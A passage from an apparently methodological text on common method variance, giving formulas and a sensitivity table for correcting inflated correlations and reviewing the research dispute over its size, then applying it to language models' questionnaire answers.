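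For fine-tuned variants, the group to resample is usually the training dataset, with both seeds kept together. Resampling the writers would be better, but three writers can form only ten different samples, too few for a useful interval. Resampling also cannot remove bias. If the same judge favours bold replies in every family, the resulting false correlation will appear in nearly every sample, and the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

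### Varying the assumed method variance

When only one method is available, the data cannot show how much of the variance comes from it. The researcher can still calculate what the trait correlation would be under different assumptions. Combining the marker formula with the correction for error gives

trait correlation = (r − m) / (reliability − m)

where m is now an assumed share of method variance. For the questionnaire in the worked example, r is 0.50 and the reliability is 0.80.

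| Assumed method variance | Implied trait correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 |

An observed correlation could be entirely due to the method if the method's share of the variance is as large as the correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.50 disappears only if half the variance comes from the method. A weak method effect could therefore explain a correlation of 0.15, but explaining 0.70 would require a very strong one. Like the marker formula, this calculation assumes that the method affects both traits equally and in the same direction.

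With two methods, the uncertain quantity is how much they overlap. If c is the covariance between their method parts, the trait correlation is

(different-trait correlation − c) / (same-trait correlation − c)

using the correlations between methods. With 0.20 and 0.50, the estimate is 0.40 if c is zero, 0.25 if c is 0.10 and zero if c is 0.20. A researcher who reports this range lets readers judge the overlap for themselves.

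### The dispute over human research

These corrections matter more in practice when the bias is larger, and researchers who study people still disagree about how large it is. Podsakoff and colleagues collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses that compared ratings from one source with ratings from different sources. The same-source correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large as the different-source ones, depending on whether the two variables were favourable or unfavourable.

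These ratios can overstate the error in the same-source figures, because correlations between different sources are often too low. In the worked example, the questionnaire correlation of 0.50 is 2.5 times the between-method correlation of 0.20, but only 1.25 times the true value of 0.40. A second source may also know less about the person than the first, which would widen the gap even if the first source's ratings were unbiased.

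Bozionelos and Simmering argue that serious distortion is rare. They cite a meta-analysis by Lance and colleagues in which correlations between measures from the same respondent were no higher than estimates of the true correlations. Measurement error had lowered the correlations about as much as method variance had raised them. Bozionelos and Simmering also reviewed 1,710 studies in personnel research and found that the tests reported in those studies seldom showed a problem. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* used a marker variable to reanalyse 216 correlations and estimated the inflation at 0.10 or less.

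Podsakoff and colleagues reply that much of this evidence comes from tests that do not work. This objection seems right for the literature reviews. Bozionelos and Simmering themselves report that most of the tests performed poorly in simulations, so a long record of negative results from them is weak evidence. The objection doesn't apply to the meta-analysis by Lance and colleagues, which compared correlations directly.

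The sceptics also rely on a simulation in *Common methods variance detection in business research* (2016). At typical reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.90, method variance inflated correlations only when it exceeded 60% of the total variance. The additive score model gives a much lower threshold. Under that model, with a reliability of 0.88, method variance of 24% and a true correlation of 0.30, the observed correlation would be 0.30 × (0.88 − 0.24) + 0.24 = 0.43. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how a simulation models the method's effect on scores.

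Other figures suggest that the additive model overstates how much shared methods inflate correlations in human data. If a single method effect contributed 24% of the variance to every score, unrelated variables would correlate at 0.24. Yet Bozionelos and Simmering report a median correlation of 0.16 in published personnel research. Some of those correlations presumably involve different methods, but much of the method variance must either be specific to one measure or cancel out. In *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) similarly propose that several sources of method variance affect each measure, and that the sources two measures share raise their correlation while the others lower it.

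The human figures can't settle the question for language models, because models' answering habits are much stronger in at least some formats. Meyer and colleagues found an 81–90% share of directional bias in models' raw questionnaire answers. That is above even the sceptics' threshold of 60%, so two scales without reverse-keyed items could still show a false correlation.
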